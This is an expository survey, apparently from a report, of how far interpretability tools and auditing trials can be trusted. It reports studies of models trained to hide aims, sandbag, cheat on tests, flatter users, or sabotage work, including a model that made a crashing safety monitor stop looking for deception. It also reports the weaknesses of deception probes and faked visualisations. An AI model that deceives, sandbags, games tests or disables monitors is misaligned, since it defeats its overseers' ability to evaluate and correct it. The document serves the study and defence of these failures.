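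Tools that read activations don't always help to predict behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected cases of unexpected behaviour in language models and edited the prompts to find out what had caused it. They then asked AI agents to predict the results of these edits. Agents with activation-reading tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Practical comparisons like this one are needed because of the doubts about causal scrubbing scores.

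### Averages over the tested inputs

Success rates and scrubbing scores are averages over the chosen test inputs, so they can hide a rare mechanism. Suppose a model behaves as an explanation predicts except when a trigger phrase appears, which happens on one input in 10,000. A test on 2,000 random inputs has an 82% chance of including no trigger. If it includes one, the success rate falls by only 0.05 percentage points. The explanation would score almost perfectly while omitting the mechanism an auditor most needs to know about.

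Interventions therefore best support claims that a mechanism is present and has an effect on inputs like those tested, for example that the model identifies the spider before it counts the legs. They are also good at refuting explanations, as they did with the induction account and the GPT-2 circuits. They are much weaker evidence that a mechanism is absent. To rule out a hidden aim, researchers would have to account for everything that could affect the model's behaviour, including on inputs nobody has tried, and even the best explanations here leave a good part of the tested behaviour unexplained. Trials on models with planted aims can measure how often auditors find them.

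Passing an intervention test shows that an explanation holds on average over the tested inputs. Concluding that it also holds for other inputs from the same source requires the same statistical assumptions as ordinary testing, and showing that it holds for every input requires a proof.

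## Visualisations and other after-the-fact explanations

Researchers need an explanation to test before they intervene on a model. Those who don't have one yet can leave the model unchanged and use a program to produce a picture or a ranking that seems to account for its behaviour. Such post-hoc explanations are easy to produce and to show to non-specialists, but they can easily persuade people that a model has a property it lacks.

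### Four kinds of display

A **saliency map** colours each pixel of an image by its apparent importance to the network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how fast the score for a label changes as each pixel changes. For a model that computes 3a − 2b, the gradient is (3, −2), so a small increase in a raises the score and a small increase in b lowers it. If the map of a knee X-ray is brightest over the joint, people infer that the network diagnoses arthritis from the joint rather than, say, the hospital's tag in the corner.

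**Feature visualisation** describes a unit inside the network. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's activation. If the result looks like feathers, people infer that the unit detects feathers.

**Influence functions** rank training examples by their estimated effect on one of the network's decisions. If the top examples for a photograph of a wolf show wolves in many settings, people infer that the network has learned to recognise wolves, but if they all show snow, people suspect it has learned to recognise snow.

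An **adversarial example** is an input with a small change that makes the network give a wrong answer. Programs often find the change by following the gradient. If only visible changes work, people infer that the network is robust.

### The unsupported step

The reasoning from a saliency map to a property usually goes like this:

1. A program computes a map from the network and a photograph of a dog.
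2. The map is brightest on the dog.
3. **The map would look different if the network had relied on something else. (Unsupported)**
4. So the network relied on the dog.
5. So it relies on the dog in other photographs too.

More photographs can support the generalisation in step 5, but not step 3, which is about how the map would look for a different network. The other displays need a similar assumption. For example, a search that finds no adversarial example is reassuring only if it would have found one in a network that wasn't robust.

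Step 3 amounts to a claim that the map has a high likelihood ratio. Checking this claim requires networks that lack the property, such as networks with random weights, which are easy to make and haven't learned anything.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared saliency maps from trained networks with maps from the same networks after their weights were randomised. They randomised the layers cumulatively, from last to first, and also randomised each layer on its own. The networks classified photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

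| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the score for a small change in each pixel | Map changes (pass) |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at a late layer to highlight whole regions | Map changes (pass) |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU | Almost no change (fail) |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the two previous maps | Almost no change (fail) |
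| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Averages the gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference | Mixed |

For the last two methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but randomising the top layers scrambled the positive and negative values almost immediately. A viewer who looked only at where the map was bright would have missed the scrambling.

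In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer, and integrated gradients showed the digit's shape. The researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such maps for legitimate explanations.

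This is partly because the black background pixels in the digit images have the value zero. Multiplying zero by any gradient gives zero, so a gradient × input map shows the digit's shape even if the gradients are random.

A second reason is that image networks usually apply the same small filter at every position. In a network with one such layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLU units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so the saliency map outlines objects even if the filter is random. The researchers also ran an edge detector, a standard image-processing program that uses no neural network, and its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

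A map that looks the same for a trained and an untrained network has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should hardly change anyone's confidence that the network has the property.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. Gradient maps pass because they change when the weights are randomised, but an auditor needs to distinguish between two well-trained networks, one that uses the joint and one that uses the hospital tag. Researchers sometimes overlook this. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new image classifier, finds that its maps change considerably, and suggests that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", although the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

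### The choice of task

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that a method can fail the test because of a peculiarity of the images. If an image contains nothing but a digit, a good map for the trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may reasonably do so too, so the similarity doesn't show that the method ignores the network.

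They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on something that a random one wouldn't single out:

- **Missing halves.** The network had to recognise whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.
- **Digits with shapes.** The images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network had to name the digit and another the added shape.
- **Pairs of photographs.** An image might show an espresso next to a baboon, and the network had to name the object from the first of two groups, here the espresso.

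Guided backpropagation passed the test on all three tasks. For the paired objects, its map for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while its map for a random network highlighted both objects. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also criticises the version of the test that randomises layers starting from the last.

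This criticism corrects the verdict on guided backpropagation but doesn't make the method's maps of ordinary photographs more informative. If the map of a bird looks the same with random weights, it is no evidence about the trained network, whatever the reason for the similarity. The likelihood ratio depends on both the method and the task, so a method can be informative for one task and useless for another. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the test, that nobody should explain a model with maps that don't depend on it. But they worry that most methods can meet this requirement on some task, which would make it too weak for choosing between methods.

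Comparing trained and randomised networks has also revealed a problem with explanations of language models. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to split a model's activations into features, then have an AI system describe each feature and score how well the description predicts when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports such scores for models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, before and after randomising their weights. The scores of the trained and randomised models were much closer to each other than to those of a control. One possible reason is that even a random network passes on information about the words in its input, so a feature can match a real pattern in the text without reflecting anything the model has learned. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that a feature reveals a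 learned mechanism.

### Feathers that look like doughnuts

Feature visualisations are easy to fake. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. Let F be the activation of an existing feather unit and D that of a doughnut unit. A small added classifier outputs E = 1 for natural photographs and E = 0 for the artificial images that appear during visualisation. With a large constant k, the new unit A computes, in outline,

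A = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)) + ReLU(D − kE)

For a photograph, the second term is zero, so A equals F. During visualisation, the first term is zero, so A equals D and the program draws a doughnut.

The researchers added this circuit to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier. They could swap the visualisations between units or replace them with an arbitrary image such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the added classifier was occasionally wrong.

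A second method needed no classifier. Visualisations usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added a component that acts only when activation exceeds ordinary levels. In one layer of another network, the component made the visualisations of all 512 units almost identical without changing the network's accuracy.

Both methods require access to the weights, which a developer has when an outside auditor inspects its model. Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether such deception is realistic, but they conclude that visualisations aren't reliable for auditors who didn't train the model.

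They then examined an ordinary Inception-V1 network. If a visualisation for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should excite roughly the same units as photographs of cats. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored about 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The visualisations may still show the right object, but the network processes them along a largely different path from photographs, so they are poor evidence of how it recognises a real cat.

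Better drawing can't completely solve the problem, because a visualisation shows only where a unit's activation is highest. Consider two units with one input x between 0 and 1:

f(x) = x^10
g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)^10

The functions f and g are both lowest at x = 0 and highest at x = 1, so they have the same visualisation. At x = 0.5, however, f is about 0.001 and g is about 0.999. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no prediction based on the highest and lowest points is guaranteed to be better than always guessing the value halfway between them. Exact prediction is guaranteed only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with one input.

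The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks may behave more regularly. The researchers recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it.

### Shortcuts that the user doesn't know about

Saliency maps are often meant to reveal shortcuts, in which a network relies on an irrelevant feature that correlated with the right answer in training. For example, one network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

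They planted shortcuts in networks that classified X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. For example, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a network as biased if adding the planted signal to other images switched its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time. A normal network switched its answer less than 10% of the time for every signal.

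The table gives the similarity between maps for the hand X-rays with the tag. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. The "ideal" map highlights only the tag.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased network and ideal map, with tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network and ideal map, with tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
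| Biased and normal networks, without tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

(SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image.)

The first row shows that the maps can highlight a visible tag if the user knows to include it. But the values in the second row are nearly as high, so the maps also tend to highlight the tag when the network doesn't use it. For the dog photographs, the gradient map was closer to the ideal map for the normal network (0.76) than for the biased one (0.71). None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

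The third row is for a user who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the shortcut to such a user. For guided backpropagation, the value of 0.75 supports this directly, because the two networks' maps look alike. For the other methods, the maps differ, but an engineer normally has only one network and wouldn't know what the difference meant. Comparing several networks might still help. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and its full title makes the more positive claim that some "May be Effective".

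The 2022 experiment also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. Besides SmoothGrad and influence functions, the researchers tested TCAV. This method measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes.

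| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Biased network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Biased network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The figures are median ratings. Only people who received both a warning and TCAV tended to reject the biased network. With SmoothGrad, the biased network was rated one point lower than the normal one. The maps may have helped slightly, but this difference is weak evidence, since people with a warning and no explanation rated the biased network one point higher than the normal one. With influence functions, both networks were rated 3, with or without a warning.

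### Why influence rankings are fragile

Influence rankings can make a shortcut look like sound learning. One common check counts how many of the top-ranked training examples share the test image's class. If all the X-rays with a tag belong to one class, a network that relies on the tag may score well. Adebayo and colleagues describe the result as "illusory confidence". In their experiment, tagged training images did rise in the ranking for the biased network, but to see this, someone had to know about the tag and choose a tagged test image.

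The estimates themselves can also be wrong. The direct way to measure an example's influence is to remove it and train the network again, which takes far too long to repeat for every example. Influence functions use a shortcut of their own. For a model with a single weight and n training examples, the estimated change in the loss on a test image after removing one example is

(g_test × g_train) / (n × h)

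Here g_test and g_train are the gradients of the two images' losses with respect to the weight. The number h is the curvature of the training loss, which is high if the loss rises steeply when the weight moves away from its trained value.

Suppose both gradients are 1, n is 1,000 and h is 0.1. The estimated change is 0.01. If h is 0.01, the estimate is 0.1. If h is −0.01, the estimate is −0.1, and an example that seemed to help now seems to do harm. In a simple linear model, the loss curves upwards and h is positive. The loss of a deep network can be almost flat in some directions and curve downwards in others, so small errors in the curvature can change the ranking completely. *Influence functions in deep learning are fragile* is a 2020 paper on the subject by Basu, Pope and Feizi.

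### Attribution scores that many models share

Feature attribution is the general term for scoring how much each input contributed to an answer, whether the inputs are pixels or entries on a loan application. Two popular methods are integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature to different combinations of the others. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties that these share:

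- **Complete.** The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a reference set, called the baseline.
- **Linear.** If the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

These properties sound desirable, but they make the scores depend on how the model behaves far from the input in question. With only one feature, completeness alone fixes the score. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline x = 0, so that the score is f(1) − f(0), and compare three models:

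| Model | Score | Effect of slightly increasing x from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 0.5 | 0 | None |
| f(x) = \|x − 0.5\| | 0 | Output rises |
| f(x) = 1 − 2\|x − 0.6\| | 0.4 | Output falls |

A relevant feature can have a score of zero, and a feature can have a positive score even if increasing it doesn't raise the output. The plain gradient gives the correct direction in all three cases.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem affects every complete and linear method if the possible models include simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks normally do. Suppose a user wants to know whether a model responds to small changes in a feature. Whatever rule the user applies to the scores, in the worst case

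(share of unresponsive models recognised) + (share of responsive models recognised) ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves a total of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials in which Shapley values (the scores that SHAP estimates) close to zero were taken as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. The theorem shows that this inference isn't valid in general, but not that the study's conclusion was false.

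Since worst-case models may be rare, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether the scores could show which features the network was sensitive to, and whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. The image test concerned single pixels, so a map that ranks them badly might still identify an important region.

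A separate theorem in *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring features individually can fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated. It also gives a positive result for methods that score groups of features together.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, which is to change the feature and run the model. Suppose the user wants to detect whether a 5% change in ten features can alter the output by more than 1%, and the output can't change faster than the inputs. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect this more than 90% of the time without false alarms. For a single feature, their formula gives 92% after only five runs:

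1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01/0.05)^5 ≈ 0.92

The amount of computation rises so steeply with the number of features that nobody could check all the pixels of a photograph this way. The method is practical for testing a particular suspicion, such as that the network relies on a watermark.

Been Kim co-wrote this paper, *Don't trust your eyes* and both studies led by Adebayo, so these criticisms are not fully independent. But the experiments test different methods in different ways, and anyone can check the theorems.

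### Finding faults

Visualisations are most useful when nobody yet knows what to test. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's outputs near one input. They used it to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Someone who sees a map highlighting the snow can hypothesise that the network relies on it, then test this by editing the background. If removing the snow changes the output from "wolf" to "dog", the network depends on the background for that photograph, whether or not the map was reliable.

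A picture can refute a property more easily than it can establish one. A single adversarial example shows that a network is not robust, even if the program that found it rarely finds one.

If the program finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how often it finds adversarial examples in networks that aren't robust. Suppose, for illustration, that it finds one in 90% of such networks. Finding none then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.1 = 10, which would raise an auditor's confidence in the network's robustness from 50% to 91%. If the program finds one in only 10% of such networks, the ratio is 1/0.9, and confidence rises to just 53%. Likewise, the strength of the evidence from a saliency map that shows nothing suspicious depends on how often such maps reveal a problem when there is one.

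A saliency map that highlights something suspicious is not itself a counterexample, because maps also highlighted the hospital tag for networks that ignored it. Someone still has to edit the image and run the network on it to see whether the output changes.

Programmers can turn such an observation into an automatic check. In *Towards Automatic Translation of Machine Learning Visual Insights to Analytical Assertions*, Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024) searched 54,070 computational notebooks, which combine code, charts and notes. They found 269 cases where a programmer had written a check that matched an ordinary chart of data or results. The checks often left out part of what the chart showed. In their small trial with six of these charts, ChatGPT could also suggest suitable checks, sometimes from the code alone.

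A developer could check for reliance on the hospital tag by pasting it into 10,000 randomly chosen X-rays and requiring that the diagnosis never changes. If the network passes, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the tag changes the diagnosis on at most 0.03% of similar X-rays. The developer can repeat the check after every round of training without having to interpret a picture. But the check covers only the tag, so a network that relied on the type of scanner could still pass.

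## Trials on models whose hidden property is known

A developer can write a check for the hospital tag only after someone suspects the tag. Researchers measure how well a method finds unsuspected properties by training a property into a model, such as a secret loyalty or a habit of failing tests on purpose. They then give the model to investigators who don't know what the property is. Some investigators can only chat with the model, while others can also inspect its weights and activations or search its training data. The researchers count how often each group or tool finds the property.

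A likelihood ratio also requires models without the property. Let d be the detection rate, the share of bad models that a method flags, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of good models that it flags. If a model passes, the ratio in favour of its being good is

(1 − f) / (1 − d)

A method that misses half of the bad models can't do better than a ratio of 2, even if it never raises a false alarm.

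### Triggers planted in image classifiers

An early trial of this kind used trojans, which are planted links between a trigger and a wrong output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained 12 trojans into an image classifier. Four used a small patch as the trigger, such as a smiley face that made the network label the image "bullfrog". Four used the style of the whole picture. The other four used an everyday object. For example, the network tended to label any photograph containing a fork as a cicada. For each patch or style, the researchers altered only one training image in 3,000.

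They first tried 16 saliency methods on images that contained a trigger patch, and compared each map with the patch's true position. Most of the methods barely outperformed an edge detector, if at all. The test also relied on images containing the trigger, which an auditor who was unaware of it wouldn't have.

Feature synthesis tools don't need such images, because they construct pictures that push the network towards a chosen answer. Casper and colleagues showed the results of nine such tools to 1,000 people, who had to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. On average, people were right no more than 50% of the time with any single tool, and no tool worked for the style triggers. The three best tools came from research on fooling networks. Pictures made to activate units inside the network helped less than pictures made to activate the output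 unit for the wrong answer, probably because many units together recognise a trigger.

Every question in this trial concerned a real trigger, and the right answer was always among the options, so the results don't show how often the same pictures would make people suspect a normal network.

### Language models that conceal an aim

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored, and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams in the trial found this hidden aim without knowing it in advance.

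Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, and a team that has learned the answer can't take part again. Researchers have therefore replaced human investigators with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of probing conversations at once.

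*AuditBench* extends this to 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with either conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either with only good examples of keeping quiet or with a stricter method that also penalises confessions.

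The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can chat with the model under investigation in every run, and in most runs it also gets one extra tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and a second AI system decides whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. Each combination of model and tool gets 16 runs.

| Extra tool | What it does | Behaviour found |
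|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with helper | The model continues a piece of plain text instead of answering a user | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with helper | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with helper | The agent writes the start of the model's answer, and the model continues it | 51.6% |
| These three without helper | The agent has to think of all the inputs itself | 34.5–35.0% |
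| Petri | Transcripts of 50 worrying conversations that another auditing program held with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a direction associated with honesty to the model's activations | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes many varied inputs. It makes a large difference because the agent tends not to use its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent had text completion but no helper, it never tried text completion.

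These rates limit how much a clean audit could reassure anyone. Even if the agent always recognised a correct guess and never accused a good model, it would still miss 42% of the planted behaviours with the best tool. A clean audit would then have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.42, or about 2.4, which would raise confidence that a model is good from 50% to 70%. For the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training against confessing, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. That gives a ratio of about 1.3 and would raise confidence from 50% to 56%.

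The false-alarm rate is unknown because *AuditBench* does not penalise wrong guesses. An agent that names the right behaviour among nine wrong ones counts as successful, but in a real audit someone would have to find out which of the ten suspicions was true.

### Whether access to internals helped

Five of the tools in *AuditBench* read or change the model's activations. They helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the simpler training against confessing. On these models, the agent's success rate averaged 46.9% with the five tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. One of the five, honesty steering, did 11 points worse than chat, and the other four averaged about 51%. On models that had learned from conversations, the success rate was about 34% with or without these tools. On models with the stricter training against confessing, the agent did 3 to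 4 points worse with the tools than without them.

Even this mixed result may slightly overstate how well the tools work, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed them on 12 models with the simpler training, and some of those 12 also appear in the results.

The tools often produced relevant evidence that the agent didn't use well. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produces the outputs needed to pass the tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Other tools misled it. Models under honesty steering often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent then spent its time on these false leads.

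Sparse autoencoder features clearly helped in one case, where the model had a planted scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when users discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, it succeeded in 8 runs, because features related to regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But text completion and prefilling with a helper each succeeded in 15 runs on the same kind of model, so access to internals wasn't necessary.

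Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with models that use a secret but deny knowing it. One model gives hints about a hidden word, one follows an instruction written in code, and one answers as if it knows the user's gender. Methods that read the activations were consistently useful to an AI auditor trying to guess the secret, but methods that use only the model's output, above all prefilling, did best in every setting.

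An auditor with full access can combine questioning with inspection of the model's internals, so these results don't justify refusing that access. They do weaken the claim that inspection would reveal what questioning misses, because neither worked well on the hardest models.

### Trials that include innocent models

A trial by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic revealed false alarms in the search for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. A model that sandbagged in a test of dangerous capabilities could seem safer than it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tasks. The other three were benign, though two of them had harmless quirks, such as using too many double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to find the models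 that sandbagged.

The second team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying out prompts and examining activations. It then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could also train the models. The table shows the team's estimated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
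| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |

The team classified one model correctly at first, and two in the end. In the first phase it flagged all three benign models but only one of the two sandbaggers, so the likelihood ratio of a flag was 0.5/1 = 0.5. This would make a flag evidence that a model was benign, but five models are too few to support that conclusion. The team probably exaggerated its confidence because the rules rewarded high numbers. Still, it told the referee that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

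The team's most instructive mistake was about Yew, a copy of a small model padded with layers that do nothing. The team had been told that the small model was benign. They expected Yew to be larger and more capable than it was, so its ordinary errors looked deliberate.

Access to internals would have helped here. Deception probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, gave Cedar high scores on many tasks and gave no other model high scores as consistently. But the probes also reacted to double negatives, and the team mostly ignored them because it couldn't establish that they measured deception. Even a correct tool helps an auditor only if earlier trials have given good reason to trust it.

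The most useful method was to train a model on a single correct answer from a test and see how much its score improved on the rest. Cedar improved so much that the team reversed its verdict. Oak would have improved by 35 percentage points on the task where it was sandbagging, but the team ran out of time to try this. Some benign models improved too, including Baobab, which gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the team continued to suspect it.

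Taylor and colleagues therefore distinguish removing sandbagging from detecting it. Training on one example always restored at least the full performance of the sandbagging models, which is enough for an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do. But the training didn't reliably show which models had been sandbagging.

Anthropic had a better result in January 2026, on an easier problem. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but not to hide the sabotage. They added two benign models and ran a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and an experienced human auditor had two hours to study the results. In one conversation, a model that was supposed to repair a crashing safety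 monitor made the monitor stop looking for deception instead.

The human auditor classified all five models correctly. The automated auditor on its own exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements of their intention, but its overall summaries omitted this evidence and its average scores didn't reflect it. The human found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

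A method can classify all five models correctly and still have a high error rate. If it misses none of the three saboteurs, the formula for clean tests gives 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below 63%. If it raises no false alarms on the two benign models, the same formula gives an upper limit of 78% on its false-alarm rate.

### Probes for deception

Probes take so little compute that researchers can test them on many more cases than a team of people could examine. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total is above a threshold. To find the weights, researchers usually collect activations from two contrasting situations. In the sandbagging trial, for example, the team told each model to play either an honest or a dishonest character, then added a true or false statement.

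Papers often report a probe's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best probe in *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that use tools under pressure, reached 0.979 for detecting falsification, but its detection rates are less impressive. The last two columns are calculated from those rates as if the false-alarm rate applied to whole runs.

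| False alarms | Falsified runs detected | Likelihood ratio of an alarm, for falsification | Likelihood ratio of no alarm, for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 56.8% | 28 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 18.9% | 19 | 1.2 |

At the 2% setting, an alarm would raise an auditor's estimate of the probability of falsification from 50% to about 97%, while no alarm would raise the estimated probability of honesty from 50% to only 69%. The probe is therefore much better at showing that falsification occurred than at showing that it did not. A stricter threshold weakened both kinds of evidence because the detection rate fell faster than the false-alarm rate.

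Even the ratio of 28 is probably too high, because *AgentDecept* counts detections per run but false alarms per turn, and a run has many turns. If an honest run has ten turns, each with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18%, and the ratio falls to about 3. If 1% of all runs contained falsification, a run that raised an alarm would then have a 3% chance of containing it, instead of the 22% that a ratio of 28 implies.

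The agent that falsified its work was a Gemini model, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while it processed a record of the run. This shows that one model's activations can reflect deception in a text that it reads. A probe on the deceiving model itself might do better or worse.

Probes can fail in new situations. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained only on neutrally written examples stopped working after trivial changes of style. Training them on four styles was enough to make them work on styles they hadn't seen. The probes also detected whether the model had been told to deceive rather than whether it had done so, which is a harder problem. Detecting such an instruction could be a useful warning, but it doesn't establish that a particular answer is false. A model with an aim acquired in training could also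 deceive without being told to, so the signal these probes rely on might be missing.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) likewise found that probes respond to an intention to deceive, and that they sometimes flag honest answers. The wording of the training instructions accounted for about 70% of the variation in performance. The best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them and use a matching probe for each, but an auditor looking for an unknown aim wouldn't know which probe to choose.

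### Whether planted properties resemble natural ones

All these rates come from properties that someone planted, and natural ones may be easier or harder to find. Researchers usually plant a property by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, almost entirely on examples of that property. The best evidence that planted properties can be too easy to find comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), which studied 33 models with planted properties, such as false beliefs about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice.

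Researchers ran each altered model and the original it was made from on the opening words of 10,000 random web pages, then averaged the difference between their activations. The difference revealed the planted property even though the pages were unrelated to it. For the model with false beliefs about baking, the difference translated into words like "culinary". Adding the difference to the model's activations made it bring up baking when a user asked for a joke about a barista.

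An AI agent with this information and five questions to each model identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. Of all these trials, this one shows the clearest advantage from access to internals, but the advantage may largely be an artefact of how researchers plant properties. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the subject. In some models, the extra text also weakened the planted belief.

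*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* may benefit from a similar artefact. The paper uses the *AuditBench* models to test two ways of comparing a model with a reference version. One looks for the single strongest direction of change in the weights, because fine-tuning was found to concentrate its effects there. But Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours in these models with a technique that can change each weight matrix in only a limited number of directions. Aims that arise naturally could develop gradually throughout training, which may leave no concentrated change to find and no earlier version without the aim for comparison.

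Researchers have responded by making planted properties harder to find. Cywiński and colleagues added ten times as much unrelated conversation to two of their three training sets, and in their trial the advantage of using the model's internals disappeared. Sheshadri and colleagues used the same 14 behaviours throughout but varied the training. The average success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest kind of model to 22.2% for the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind is closest to a future model with a natural hidden aim, so they advise testing tools on all of them.

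Planted properties can also be unrealistically hard to detect. In the sandbagging trial, the designers knew the usual detection methods and built the models to evade them. A developer who wanted to deceive an evaluator might do the same, but training is less likely to produce such a model by accident. The designers also trained the sandbagging in directly, so the models didn't have to write out reasoning that an auditor might have read. In an earlier practice round with simpler models, the investigators caught one of two sandbaggers, moderately suspected the other, and raised no false alarms. Taylor and colleagues add that their models may have been easier to correct by training than a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

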